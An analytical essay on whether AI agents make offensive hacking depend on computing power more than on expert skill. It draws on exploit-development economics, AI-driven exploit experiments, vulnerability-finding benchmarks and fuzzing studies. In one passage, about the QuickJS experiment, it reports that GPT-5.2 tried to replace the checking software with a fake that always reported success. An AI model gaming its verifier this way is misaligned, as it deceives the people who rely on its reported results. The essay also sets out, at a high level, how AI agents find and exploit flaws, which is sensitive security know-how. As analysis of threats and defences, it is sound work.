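# When AI Makes Hacking Depend on Computing Power Instead of Expertise

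## What limits an attacker: skill and computing power

Offensive hacking means making a computer system do something its owner never permitted, such as handing over files or running a stranger's program. Criminals do it for money, governments for espionage and sabotage, and security testers by invitation. For decades, the hard parts needed people with rare skills, so an organisation could mount about as many serious attacks as its experts had time for. Offence is skill-limited when the number and quality of attacks depend mainly on how many experts the attacker can employ. Language models can now do some of the experts' work, and how much they do depends partly on how much computation somebody pays for. Offence becomes compute-limited when the number and quality of attacks depend mainly on how much AI computation an attacker can buy or steal. Experts take years to train, but anyone with money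 can rent computation by the hour, so a shift from skill-limited to compute-limited offence would change who can attack and how often.

### Flaws, exploits and the stages of an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per thousand lines of code before thorough review. Most bugs do not weaken security, and only some vulnerabilities are useful to an intruder. An exploit is a working program or procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain an unauthorised result. Its developers usually start with a proof of concept that works in one case, then work to make it reliable on every version a target might be running.

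A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, who has had zero days to fix it. An n-day is a vulnerability that has been disclosed but not yet patched everywhere. According to the software company Red Hat, some people call a flaw a zero-day for as long as no patch exists, even if the public knows about it. Attackers need zero-days against targets that install every update promptly, but an n-day often works against everyone else. Ablon and Bogart give the example of Conficker, a computer worm that still infected nearly a million machines six years after its discovery and the release of a patch.

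A full attack has five stages. The attacker finds a flaw, builds an exploit for it, breaks into a first machine, moves through the network to the machines that matter, and uses the access, for instance by stealing data or encrypting it for ransom. Some attacks skip the first two stages, because an email can trick an employee into revealing a password, which requires no software flaw.

Some stages of a cyberattack cost more than others. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate what a Google expert of median skill would need to repeat thirteen famous attacks, including Stuxnet and WannaCry, without AI. They divided each attack into seven stages and called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least a tenth of the total resources. Weaponization, roughly the preparation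 of exploits and malicious software, was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen cases and averaged 36% of the cost, or about $207,000. Reconnaissance, the gathering of information about the target, came next, with seven cases and an average of 19% of the cost. One extreme case can greatly change these averages. Using the access cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. A high cost also doesn't prove that a stage limits attackers, because an attacker with enough money can pay for an expensive stage and still get stuck at a cheap one for which it has no competent people.

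### What an attacker buys when it buys computation

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and sellers charge by the token. An agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line, that acts in many steps without human help. Test-time compute is the computation an agent uses on a task, as opposed to the computation used earlier to train the model. Evaluators normally cap it with a token budget, the most tokens an agent may use on one attempt. A buyer can put extra tokens into one long attempt or spread them over many short ones. For many short attempts, the relevant measure is cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For example, if two of ten $20 attempts succeed, the cost per success is $100.

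The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *More compute, more capability* (2026) that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. Models' capabilities can also be measured in human time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes at a stated success rate.

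Most of the public evidence on hacking ability comes from two kinds of test. A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a self-contained puzzle with a hidden string, the flag, which serves as a verifier, an automatic check that an agent can use to see whether its attempt has worked. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent can try a whole multi-step attack. UK AISI moved from adapting public CTF tasks to building its own ranges because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic and represented defenders' monitoring poorly (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) used two ranges, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise fully and an industrial control system that takes seven. AISI estimates that the corporate one would take a human expert about 20 hours. A high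 CTF score is therefore evidence mostly about the early stages of an attack, while a range result provides more evidence about the later ones.

### A test for the limiting factor

We can test whether skill or computation limits an attacker by comparing the effect of doubling its computation with the same people to the effect of doubling its people, with the same mix of ability, and the same computation. Whichever doubling raises output more identifies the limiting factor. If *f*(*L*, *C*) is the output of *L* experts with computation *C*, then offence is skill-limited when *f*(2*L*, *C*) is greater than *f*(*L*, 2*C*), and compute-limited when it is smaller. If neither doubling makes much difference, something else is the limit.

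What limits a single group can differ from stage to stage. An imaginary attacker has four experts and spends $5,000 a month on tokens. The invented figures below show how much each stage could produce in a month if the previous stage supplied as much as it could use.

| Stage | Output now | Twice the people | Twice the computation | Limiting factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | 20 | 23 | 38 | Computation |
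| Building an exploit | 6 | 7 | 11 | Computation |
| Getting in | 10 | 14 | 12 | Skill |
| Moving through the network | 3 | 5 | 3 | Skill |
| Using the access | 4 | 4 | 4 | Neither |

Suppose each completed attack takes one flaw, one exploit and one network. The group then finishes three attacks a month, because it can work its way through only three networks. Doubling the computation would only produce more unused exploits. Doubling the people would raise the number of attacks to four, where the last stage becomes the limit (perhaps only four victims a month will pay). The group is therefore skill-limited, even though computation limits two of its five stages. But the limit depends on what an attacker is trying to produce. If the same four people stopped after the second stage and sold their exploits, they would be compute-limited, since doubling the computation would raise their sales from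 six to eleven.

The test identifies what limits output, not what to buy next. If the four experts cost $70,000 a month, doubling them buys four more entries into networks at $17,500 each. Doubling the tokens buys only two more, but at $2,500 each, so tokens are the better bargain even though skill limits that stage. *Metrics of model ability* (2026), a note from the AI evaluation group METR, proposes plotting results against spending for an agent and for a human, then paying for the agent until the next dollar would achieve more if spent on the human. The note draws the agent's curve as flattening sooner and describes this as accurate for most tasks today. If that holds for hacking, the outcome of the two-way test depends on what the attacker already has, and a group with plenty of computation may gain little from more.

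Outsiders cannot run an experiment that varies both the skill and the computing power of a criminal gang or an intelligence service. Laboratories can vary computing power by raising and lowering a token budget, but the only evidence on human skill comes from records of how people worked.

### The trade before AI

The best records of how long exploits take to develop come from Ablon and Bogart. A private group of exploit developers, which they call BUSBY, gave them data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. Once a researcher had found an exploitable flaw, the median time to a fully working exploit was 22 days. About 71% took a month or less, and the slowest took 955 days. Finding the flaw generally took longer, but the evidence for this is weaker because BUSBY didn't record search time. Ablon and Bogart instead asked six teams and individuals in the business, who estimated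 that it took between two weeks and three months.

Counting only wages, they put the cost of an exploit at about $30,000. That may be low, because another team told them that each of its researchers delivered about four working exploits a year, which at the same wages comes to more than $50,000 per exploit. The cost is probably higher because much of what researchers find never becomes something a customer wants. Estimates of the number of top-tier researchers ranged from 300 to 3,000. At four exploits each, they could have produced between 1,200 and 12,000 a year in total.

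The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average after discovery before the underlying flaw became public. A quarter failed within about 18 months, and another quarter survived for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed only 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile, though they disclosed 40% over the full 14 years. Ablon and Bogart offer two explanations for the small overlap: flaws are so plentiful that two searchers seldom find the same one, or they are very hard to find. Their data cannot settle which is right. The difference matters a good deal for an attacker with a large token budget. If flaws are plentiful, any extra searching is likely to find more, but if they are very hard to find, extra searching helps only if the searcher is skilled enough to recognise them.

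The records end in March 2016 and come from a single source, which withheld its most sensitive material. The overlap figure compares one private stockpile with public disclosures, so two rival governments might share more or fewer flaws than it suggests. The numbers describe skill-limited offence up to 2016 and are not estimates of prices or speeds in 2026.

These people were scarce partly because the knowledge was laborious to acquire and quickly went out of date. Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living, recalls in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) that elite developers mastered the internals of font-rendering code, not because fonts interested them but because that knowledge helped them attack web browsers. Ability was also very uneven. In BUSBY's records, three of 21 researchers account for 92 of the 204 exploits that Ablon and Bogart attribute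 to individuals. It was uneven lower down the trade too, among the outsiders who collect bug bounties, which are payments that organisations offer for reporting vulnerabilities. More than 26,000 people had signed up to one bounty platform, Bugcrowd, and ten of them had taken 23% of the money. Doubling the number of people in such a field need not double its output, since a new recruit is unlikely to be as productive as the top few.

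What Ptacek calls "a scarcity of elite attention" protected a lot of bad software. Experts concentrated on browsers and phones, where the rewards were, and mostly ignored the routers, printers and databases that run in every regional bank and hospital chain. This is a practitioner's judgement and he offers no measurements, but it is consistent with there being at most a few thousand elite experts for all the world's software.

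Experts' skill did spread to other attackers through tools. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, starts from 1998, when seven members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. He thinks this was part truth and part bravado, but whatever they could do came from understanding the systems. The people whom hackers mocked as "script kiddies" understood very little and ran programs that others had written. Ablon and Bogart also describe a middle tier of people who can exploit easy targets and may use ready-made tools or modify existing exploit code. Programs are easy to copy, so one expert's work could reach thousands of users. But a packaged tool does only what its author built it to do, and a patch can make it useless. The number of attackers grew, but the supply of new exploits still depended on the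 experts.

An agent can write the tool on request. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reused a set of CTF tasks from an earlier RAND study. In that study, people given August 2025 chatbots and eight hours almost never solved the harder tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved every task in under an hour with prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. The whole set cost less than $20. None of the tasks included an active defender, which Sperisen and colleagues say future tests will need.

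There are three main views of where this leads. The first is that computing power is replacing expertise. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, advises people to start assuming that an attacker's output will soon depend on how many tokens it can use, not how many hackers it employs. The second is that better models matter more than more attempts, so extra tokens achieve little on a hard target until a more capable model is available. The third is that attackers are limited mainly by their ability to operate unnoticed inside live networks and turn access into money or intelligence, so cheap exploits alone would not produce many more successful attacks.

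## The view that computing power is replacing expertise

Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* states the first view most fully. He published it in January 2026, after an experiment changed his expectations. He calls a task industrialised when the number of tokens an organisation can spend on it limits how much of it the organisation can do. This is compute-limited offence, applied to one task at a time. His forecast covers writing exploits, breaking into networks, gaining higher privileges inside them and staying there. He doesn't claim to be certain, but he thinks it would be better to prepare for a change that never comes than to be unprepared for one that does.

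### When tokens can stand in for an expert

Heelan sets two conditions. First, an agent must be able to search for a solution without human help, which requires an environment to work in, suitable tools, and a model good enough to learn from a failed attempt and choose a sensible next one. With a weaker model, extra tokens only produce more bad guesses. Second, the agent needs a verifier that is accurate, fast and free of human involvement. Otherwise people have to sort the real successes from the false ones, and the number of people limits output again.

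Exploit development meets both conditions unusually well. An attacker can run a copy of the target program on a private machine, and the verifier only has to check whether the program did something it cannot normally do.

The argument also depends on whether the agent can search offline. Someone with a copy of a program can fail ten thousand times unnoticed and then use the one attempt that worked. Inside someone else's network, a single wrong move can alert the defenders, who may throw the intruder out and ruin the operation. If each action carried a 2% risk of detection (an invented figure), an intruder would have a 13% chance of completing 100 actions unnoticed, and using more tokens to take more actions would lower that chance. Heelan counts getting in, moving between machines, keeping access and stealing data among the tasks where the agent can't search offline, and he says his experiment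 provides less information about them.

His evidence therefore covers fewer stages of an attack than his forecast does. He thinks attackers can already find more flaws and write more exploits by using more tokens. He cites his own work and OpenAI's Aardvark project, whose developers reported that more tokens found more bugs and better ones. For the other stages, he writes, "we have to speculate". He suggests watching whether companies automate the work of site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running. Like attackers inside a network, these engineers work on live systems where one mistake, such as deleting the main database, can be irreversible. In January 2026 he knew of no company that had fully automated this work. If companies begin to sell agents that do it successfully with general-purpose models, he would consider it more likely that the same models can operate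 inside a victim's network.

### The QuickJS experiment

QuickJS is a small program that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. An agent that Heelan built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a zero-day in it. He then gave this flaw to agents built on Opus 4.5 and on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked them for working exploits in six scenarios. The scenarios differed in which protections he switched on and what the exploit had to achieve. The agents had no published exploit to copy. According to his technical write-up, *Anamnesis* (2026), their instructions covered the task and the tools but no exploitation techniques. He normally ran each model ten times per scenario, with up to 30 million tokens per run. A run that used all 30 million cost about $30 with Opus 4.5.

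The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved every scenario and Opus 4.5 solved all but two. Opus failed one of those, and Heelan never ran it on the other, the hardest scenario, because it had struggled with similar ones. He warns that ten runs are too few to rank the models. Most successes took less than an hour, and the fastest took about 30 minutes and six million tokens.

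For the hardest scenario he raised the cap to 60 million tokens. GPT-5.2 solved it in just over three hours, using 50 million tokens at a cost of about $50. But he was running four agents in parallel, so he puts the true cost closer to $150, which is the better figure for cost per success. He also stopped as soon as one agent succeeded, so we can't tell from this run whether GPT-5.2 would solve the task half the time or one time in twenty.

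Even $150 is far less than the $30,000 or so in wages that Ablon and Bogart estimated for a human-made exploit. But this comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because the human figure includes the work of finding the flaw, which Heelan's agents were given, and is for exploits good enough to sell.

Heelan calls the verifier possibly the most important part of the agent, because a model without one responds to hard requests with false successes. In one run, GPT-5.2 tried to replace part of the checking software with a fake that would always report success. With a weak verifier, a bigger token budget would have led to more cheating. Designing a sound verifier took an expert, but he could reuse it in every run without extra work. In the two-way test, Heelan kept the number of experts at one and spent more on computation as the tasks got harder. He says his budget ran out before he reached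 the limit of the models' ability. His results show that one expert can produce more by using more tokens, but they don't show how much a second expert would have added.

Heelan gives two caveats. The JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as large and as complex as QuickJS, and he only infers that models can attack them now or will soon be able to. The agents also didn't break any protection in a new way. They used known gaps, as human exploit developers usually do, but combined them in a new way. He had never seen GPT-5.2's solution to the hardest scenario and couldn't find it written down, though he wouldn't be surprised if professionals already knew it.

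heise online's *AI and Security*, a German press account, praised Heelan for publishing his prompts, tools and results. It also drew a larger conclusion, that a medium-sized criminal gang could afford to multiply the $50 by a thousand and build an arsenal of zero-day exploits for almost every internet-connected device. That doesn't follow from success with one flaw in one small program, since a thousandfold budget helps only where a longer search would eventually succeed. Heelan proposes a direct test. He wants AI companies to spend billions of tokens attacking the Linux kernel and Firefox, then publish the number of exploits, even if it is zero.

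### Why exploitation may suit language models

"You can't design a better problem for an LLM agent than exploitation research," Ptacek writes in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*. A model starts with knowledge of a vast amount of source code and every documented class of bug. Finding a flaw largely means matching those classes to new code and working out whether an attacker can reach the weak spot. Testing an exploit shows clearly whether it works, and an agent will keep trying for as long as somebody pays to run it. Ptacek estimates that human researchers spent a fifth of their time on computer science and the rest on "giant, time-consuming jigsaw puzzles", which he thinks agents can now do.

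Ptacek connects this to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI methods that used more data and computation had repeatedly outperformed those built on human expertise. Ptacek had thought a good bug-hunting agent would need many specialised analysis tools. Then he spoke to Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, whose team had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 500 validated high-severity vulnerabilities. Carlini had relied on many attempts rather than specialised tools, using a simple script that repeated one general request across a project's code and had the model recheck its own reports.

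Ptacek expected the change to come suddenly, within months. He put his forecast to veteran researchers, and none disagreed with its direction, but two thought he had made it sound too easy. One, at a large software vendor, expects layered defences to keep exploitation difficult even after flaws become easy to find, giving the advantage to people who can apply formal methods and program analysis. The other, whom Ptacek calls the smartest vulnerability researcher he knows, agrees that agents will produce working zero-days in practically everything, but only as variations on documented themes. Many techniques have never been written down, and it is unclear whether agents can rediscover them. Heelan's second caveat fits this objection, since his agents recombined known methods. The objection may matter little in practice, as Ptacek says his own most consequential findings tended to be the boring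 ones.

Some defences make an attack laborious rather than impossible. Mathias Payer, a computer security professor at EPFL in Switzerland, argues in *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* (2026) that agents make these defences useless because they can improve an exploit step by step without a person. In 2025, he says, people mostly asked chatbots to read code and report bugs, which produced many reports that nobody could reproduce. An agent that can run the program gets feedback on each attempt and corrects itself. If he is right, attackers can now get past such a defence by using some additional tokens instead of weeks of an expert's time.

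Heelan's results support the same conclusion. His fastest exploit, against the lightest protections, took six million tokens, and the one against the heaviest took 50 million, so the added defences increased the number of tokens needed but didn't stop the agent. These are two single runs with different goals, too few to measure how much difference a protection makes. Other evidence suggests that layered defences still work on better-defended software. *MAD Bugs*, a series by the security company Calif on flaws it found and exploited with AI, contrasts Ladybird, a young browser, with Chrome. An attack on Ladybird took a few hours, while a specialist team needs months for a partial break-in to Chrome that still leaves it inside a sandbox, a walled-off area meant to contain intruders. Calif attributes the difference to eighteen years of security engineering, and regards using AI to defeat those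 layers quickly as the current frontier.

### Defence as a spending contest

If attackers can buy results with tokens, defenders can too. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (April 2026), Breunig concludes that a defender must spend more tokens finding exploits in a system than attackers will spend exploiting it. "You don't get points for being clever," he writes. "You win by paying more." The title refers to the proof-of-work system used by cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, in which computers compete to add the next entry to a ledger and each computer's chance of winning depends on how much computation it performs.

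He started from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, completed AISI's simulated corporate attack in three of ten attempts and was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

Breunig argues that cheaper tokens would not end the contest between attackers and defenders. If an exploit is worth $100,000 to an attacker, the attacker can justify spending up to that much to find it, which buys 10 billion tokens at $10 per million or 20 billion at $5 per million. At either price, a defender who wants to search harder has to spend more than $100,000. Breunig expects software teams to add a hardening phase after development and review, in which agents look for exploits until the budget runs out. He also expects shared open-source code to become more valuable, because all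 the companies that depend on a library can pay to secure it. Willison (2026) agrees in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* and adds that this weakens the case for having AI write private replacements for such libraries. But Breunig notes that attackers will also spend more on attacking widely used code.

The argument has three weaknesses. Breunig makes it conditional on models continuing to find exploits as spending rises, but AISI measured progress through an undefended network with vulnerabilities in it, which is different from finding unknown flaws in well-tested software. Outspending an attacker also helps only if both sides tend to find the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart found that outsiders disclosed few of a private stockpile's flaws in a typical year. If AI searches overlap as little, a defender could spend twice as much as the attacker and still miss the flaw that the attacker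 finds. Two searches with the same model might overlap more, which would favour the defender. Finally, Breunig ties the cost of defence to the market value of an exploit, while Payer expects agents to destroy that market by making exploits a cheap commodity. The value of the break-in, such as the ransom a victim would pay, is probably a better benchmark for the cost of defence, since it needn't fall with the price of the exploit.

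Breunig put the cost of one Mythos Preview attempt at $12,500. Three months later, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave a cost of roughly $85 for a run of the same length with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about 1/147 as much.

The choice of model explains a factor of five. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens of input (text the model reads) and $125 per million of output (text it writes). Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Opus 4.5 and 4.6 at $5 and $25. The remaining factor of about 29 comes from the kind of token. Breunig's figure is exactly what 100 million tokens would cost if all were output, but *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that AISI's budgets count input, output and reasoning tokens together.

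Most of an agent's tokens are input, because at every step the model receives the record of its work so far. If that record averages 100,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, the agent uses 100 million tokens in about a thousand steps, and only one million of them are new. Sellers can cache text that the model has already processed and charge less when the model reads it again. On Opus 4.5 and 4.6, cached input costs a tenth of the normal input price. At list prices, AISI's run would have cost $500 if all its tokens had been uncached input, so it could have cost $85 only if most of them came from the cache.

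AISI gives only a total, so the last column below assumes 97 million cached tokens, two million of new input (which costs a quarter extra to store) and one million of output, a mix chosen to come close to AISI's figure. It also assumes Mythos Preview had the same caching discount as Opus.

| Model | Input, per million | Cached input, per million | Output, per million | 100 million tokens, all output | 100 million tokens, assumed mix |
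|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | $5 | $0.50 | $25 | $2,500 | $86 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | $25 | $2.50 (assumed) | $125 | $12,500 | $430 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $4,000 | $79 |

On these assumptions, a Mythos Preview attempt cost about $430. With three successes in ten, the cost per success was around $1,400, compared with nearly $42,000 at Breunig's price. Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, also estimates a few hundred dollars per attempt and calls the $12,500 "a ceiling, not a bill". He adds that neither Opus model finished the simulated attack, so $85 is the price of an attempt, not of a completed intrusion. The same mix costs less than a fifth of what it did in April at the rates in the table's last row, which come from Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* and *Pricing* for late November 2026.

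Breunig's contest still applies when attempts are cheap, because both sides pay less, but Crosley points out that lower prices let more people attack. Cheap attempts are also a problem for the view that computation is the limit. If an attempt costs less than a day of an expert's wages, few organised attackers will run short of money for tokens. Computation can limit them only if valuable targets take thousands of attempts, or far longer ones, and spending more keeps improving the chance of success.

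### Ability without skill

Schneier is more concerned with who else can now attack than with how much an expert group can produce. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* argues that for most of history, being able to do something and having the skill to do it were the same. Computers separated the two, and AI is widening the gap because a model can carry out an attack with little direction from someone who couldn't do any part of it alone.

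Schneier thinks that letting people hack without expertise removes a moral restraint that people seldom notice. Any doctor could poison someone without leaving a trace, and any bridge engineer knows where to place explosives, but murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare. He attributes this to their long training, which gives them a moral code along with their skills. People who get the ability from an AI model skip that training and often belong to no profession whose rules might bind them. Schneier offers this as an analogy, without data on hackers, and plenty of skilled hackers have worked for criminal gangs. But if he is even partly right, the new attackers will differ from the old ones in what they are willing to do, so forecasters can't estimate the threat just by scaling up the existing population of attackers.

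Schneier doubts that developers can prevent this by training models to refuse or by reporting suspicious users. He thinks these measures might delay it by a few months, because open-weight models without such controls will pass from person to person as the old hacking tools did. He also doubts that developers can remove the dangerous knowledge, since a model needs the same knowledge to find and fix flaws for defenders.

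Schneier describes a drop in the minimum skill needed to carry out an attack, whereas Heelan predicts that skill will stop limiting what the most capable groups can do. Schneier also says that all of today's models work better for skilled attackers. Novices could therefore become far more dangerous while an intelligence agency still gained more from hiring another expert than from doubling its token budget.

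## The view that better models matter more than more attempts

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, answered Breunig in an April 2026 post rejecting the comparison with proof of work. A cryptocurrency puzzle always has a solution that enough guessing will reach, so the side with more computers eventually wins. Sanfilippo argues that a search for flaws has no such guarantee. An agent that examines the same code many times takes different paths through it, but there are only so many useful paths, and after enough runs it mostly repeats itself. From then on, the limit is what he calls the model's intelligence level. He expects "better models, and faster access to such models" to win, rather than more chips.

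If he is right, an attacker whose model has already found everything it can find gains nothing by using twice as many tokens. Having twice as many experts might still help, so attacks on thoroughly searched software would again be limited by skill until a better model came out.

### Flaws beyond a weak model

Sanfilippo's example is a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Several small mistakes combine to cause the flaw. He says the weaker models he tried on it reported individual mistakes that looked like common bugs, without understanding how they fitted together. Somewhat stronger models were less likely to report anything, because they raised fewer false alarms but still couldn't find the real problem.

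Whether more attempts help depends on the chance *p* that one run finds the flaw. The chance that at least one of *M* independent runs finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*. If *p* is one in a thousand, a thousand runs have about a 63% chance of finding the flaw, and three thousand have about a 95% chance. If *p* is zero, no number of runs is enough. Sanfilippo thinks *p* is zero for a weak model on a flaw like this one, whereas Breunig's argument only requires *p* to be above zero.

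Anthropic's own tests show how much a new model can change *p*. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. If both models had the same number of attempts in these tests, Opus would need about 90 times as many to match Mythos Preview's total. Opus costs a fifth as much per token, so those attempts would cost about 18 times as much if they were the same length as Mythos Preview's. An attacker could still pay for that. But both of Opus's successes may have been on the easiest flaws, in which case more attempts would mostly have produced more exploits for those flaws.

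Mythos Preview needed many attempts too. Carlini and colleagues found the OpenBSD flaw over about a thousand runs, which cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, disputes that the flaw requires such an advanced model. His company, AISLE, runs its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. He gave eight small or cheap models the relevant piece of OpenBSD code. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run it), explained the whole flaw in one reply. Another came close, and the other six missed essential parts. This conflicts directly with Sanfilippo's account, which claims that weak models fail and names GPT-OSS-120b as a cheap model readers can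 use to check.

Fort later ran a test that helps show whether a correct answer was a lucky guess. He showed models a simpler flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD, and then the repaired code. GPT-OSS-120b recognised the repaired code as safe in all three runs, but three other models that had found the flaw also reported it in the repaired code every time. Sanfilippo's warning about false alarms seems right for those three models.

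Fort had also done part of the search by selecting the code. He replies that cheap models can read everything, so "a thousand adequate detectives" should turn up more flaws than a single brilliant one who can search only the likeliest places. But he attributes AISLE's success to the security expertise built into the system around the models. An attacker would need that expertise as well as the tokens, which makes Fort's results weaker evidence that offence is limited by compute.

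### Repeated runs and repeated findings

Even when *p* is above zero, more runs may soon stop finding anything new. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), agents tried to reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They reproduced 56 in one run and 52 in another, for a combined total of 63 different flaws. If every flaw had been equally difficult, two such runs should have covered about 79. A third attempt at the remaining flaws added one more, and further attempts added none.

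*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) found a similar pattern when models scanned the same code five times. Models found 85% of the known vulnerabilities they detected at least once in all five scans. Half of their other reports appeared in only one scan, so repeated scanning mainly added reports that somebody would have to check.

Two other studies give more support to spending on attempts. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) used rules drawn from past vulnerabilities to select 8,115 suspicious places in Pillow, an image-processing library. A small model then judged each place in ten separate scans. A typical scan reported 134 findings, and all ten together reported 243. The combined findings included 97–99% of what each of three other models reported in a single scan. One of those models, GPT-5.5, cost about $900 per scan, compared with $161 for the small model.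 Wu and colleagues didn't confirm the findings by running the code, so some are probably false.

They also checked the scans against 21 real vulnerabilities that people disclosed later. Sixteen never reached the model because the earlier steps had missed or discarded them. Of the other five, a typical scan reported one and the ten scans together reported four. More attempts therefore helped a great deal with the vulnerabilities that reached the model, but didn't help with the sixteen that never did.

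*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,457 bugs, most of them unrelated to security, that maintainers of 20 software projects had later fixed. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model, found 17.3% of them for $131 when set to reason at length. The more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol found 16.9% for $678 at medium effort. Here, extra test-time compute made up for a weaker model. But the models also tended to find and miss the same bugs. Another model had an 87% chance of finding a bug that Luna had found in all nine of its repeated runs, compared with 5% for a bug that Luna had never found.

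These results count against a strong version of Sanfilippo's view, that the choice of model nearly always matters more than the number of attempts. They don't show that a cheap model could find a flaw as subtle as the OpenBSD one, because Wu and colleagues asked their models narrow questions about preselected code, and Paina and colleagues mostly studied simpler bugs.

### A finite supply of flaws

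If searchers keep finding the same flaws, a defender who searches first can remove many that an attacker would have found. *The zero-days are numbered*, by Firefox's maker Mozilla, takes this argument furthest. Mozilla fixed 22 security flaws after a search with Opus 4.6, then another 271 after a search with Mythos Preview. The piece concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all.

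Mozilla argues that attackers had the advantage because automatic tools missed many flaws that an expert could find. An attacker could spend months of skilled work looking for one of these flaws, while the defender had to find them all. A model that finds everything an expert can find removes this gap between tools and experts. Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite researcher couldn't have found, and it doubts that future models will uncover kinds of flaw that humans can't understand, because people designed Firefox in separate parts so that they could reason about it.

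The Pillow scans give a rough idea of how well searching first could work for a defender. On average, only 5.5 of a scan's 134 findings appeared in none of the other nine scans. If a defender had run nine scans and fixed everything they reported, about 4% of the tenth scan's findings would have been left for an attacker. Findings overlapped far less among the human searchers that Ablon and Bogart studied. Rival AI systems also find some of the same flaws. Fort says in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the one flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, credited to Anthropic in an April 2026 release was one that AISLE had reported 63 days earlier.

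But an attacker may need only one flaw, and the 4% applies only if both sides use the same model and method. An attacker with a better model could find flaws that the defender's scans would never report, which is why Sanfilippo considers early access so important.

### The precedent of fuzzing

Years before language models could find software flaws, part of that work was already limited by computing power. Defenders used fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and record which ones make it crash. Böhme and Falk (2020) note in *Fuzzing* that Google had been running fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016. These fuzzers had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in more than 160 open-source projects.

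To estimate what more machines would achieve, Böhme and Falk ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using over four years of processor time. The largest set contained 263 programs, each fuzzed for six hours with four repetitions. Another contained 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, and used 20 repetitions. They assumed that twice as many machines would produce twice as many inputs per minute, and rescaled the recorded times to match. This ignores the overhead of coordinating the machines, so the real returns would be worse.

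Each doubling of the machines exposed roughly the same number of additional vulnerabilities. In eight-minute searches of the 25 programs, going from one machine to 32 exposed only about four more. Extra machines were much more effective at finding the same vulnerabilities faster. With 512 machines, a search that had taken five hours and 40 minutes would take less than a minute.

The difference arises because some flaws are much harder to trigger than others. A program might have five flaws that take one machine an average of one, two, four, eight and 16 days to find. Doubling the machines halves the time needed to find each flaw, so two machines would find the easiest in half a day. But finding the hardest in about a day would take 16 machines, and a sixth flaw in the same series would take 32. If each random input has a chance *pᵢ* of triggering flaw *i*, the expected number of flaws found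 after *n* inputs is the sum of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*n* over all the flaws. More machines increase *n* but leave each *pᵢ* unchanged, and the flaws that remain are mostly those with the smallest *pᵢ*. If all flaws were equally likely to be triggered, this pattern would disappear, and ten times as many machines would find most of them.

Böhme and Falk apply this to a hypothetical case. Suppose Google's 25,000 machines stop finding anything, so Google uses 2.5 million for a month and fixes the five critical flaws they find. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find at most five more in a month. If this pattern holds, Breunig's rule that a defender must outspend the attacker is misleading. An attacker who spends twice as much as the defender gets only the extra flaws that one doubling of machines yields, though even that might produce the single flaw they need.

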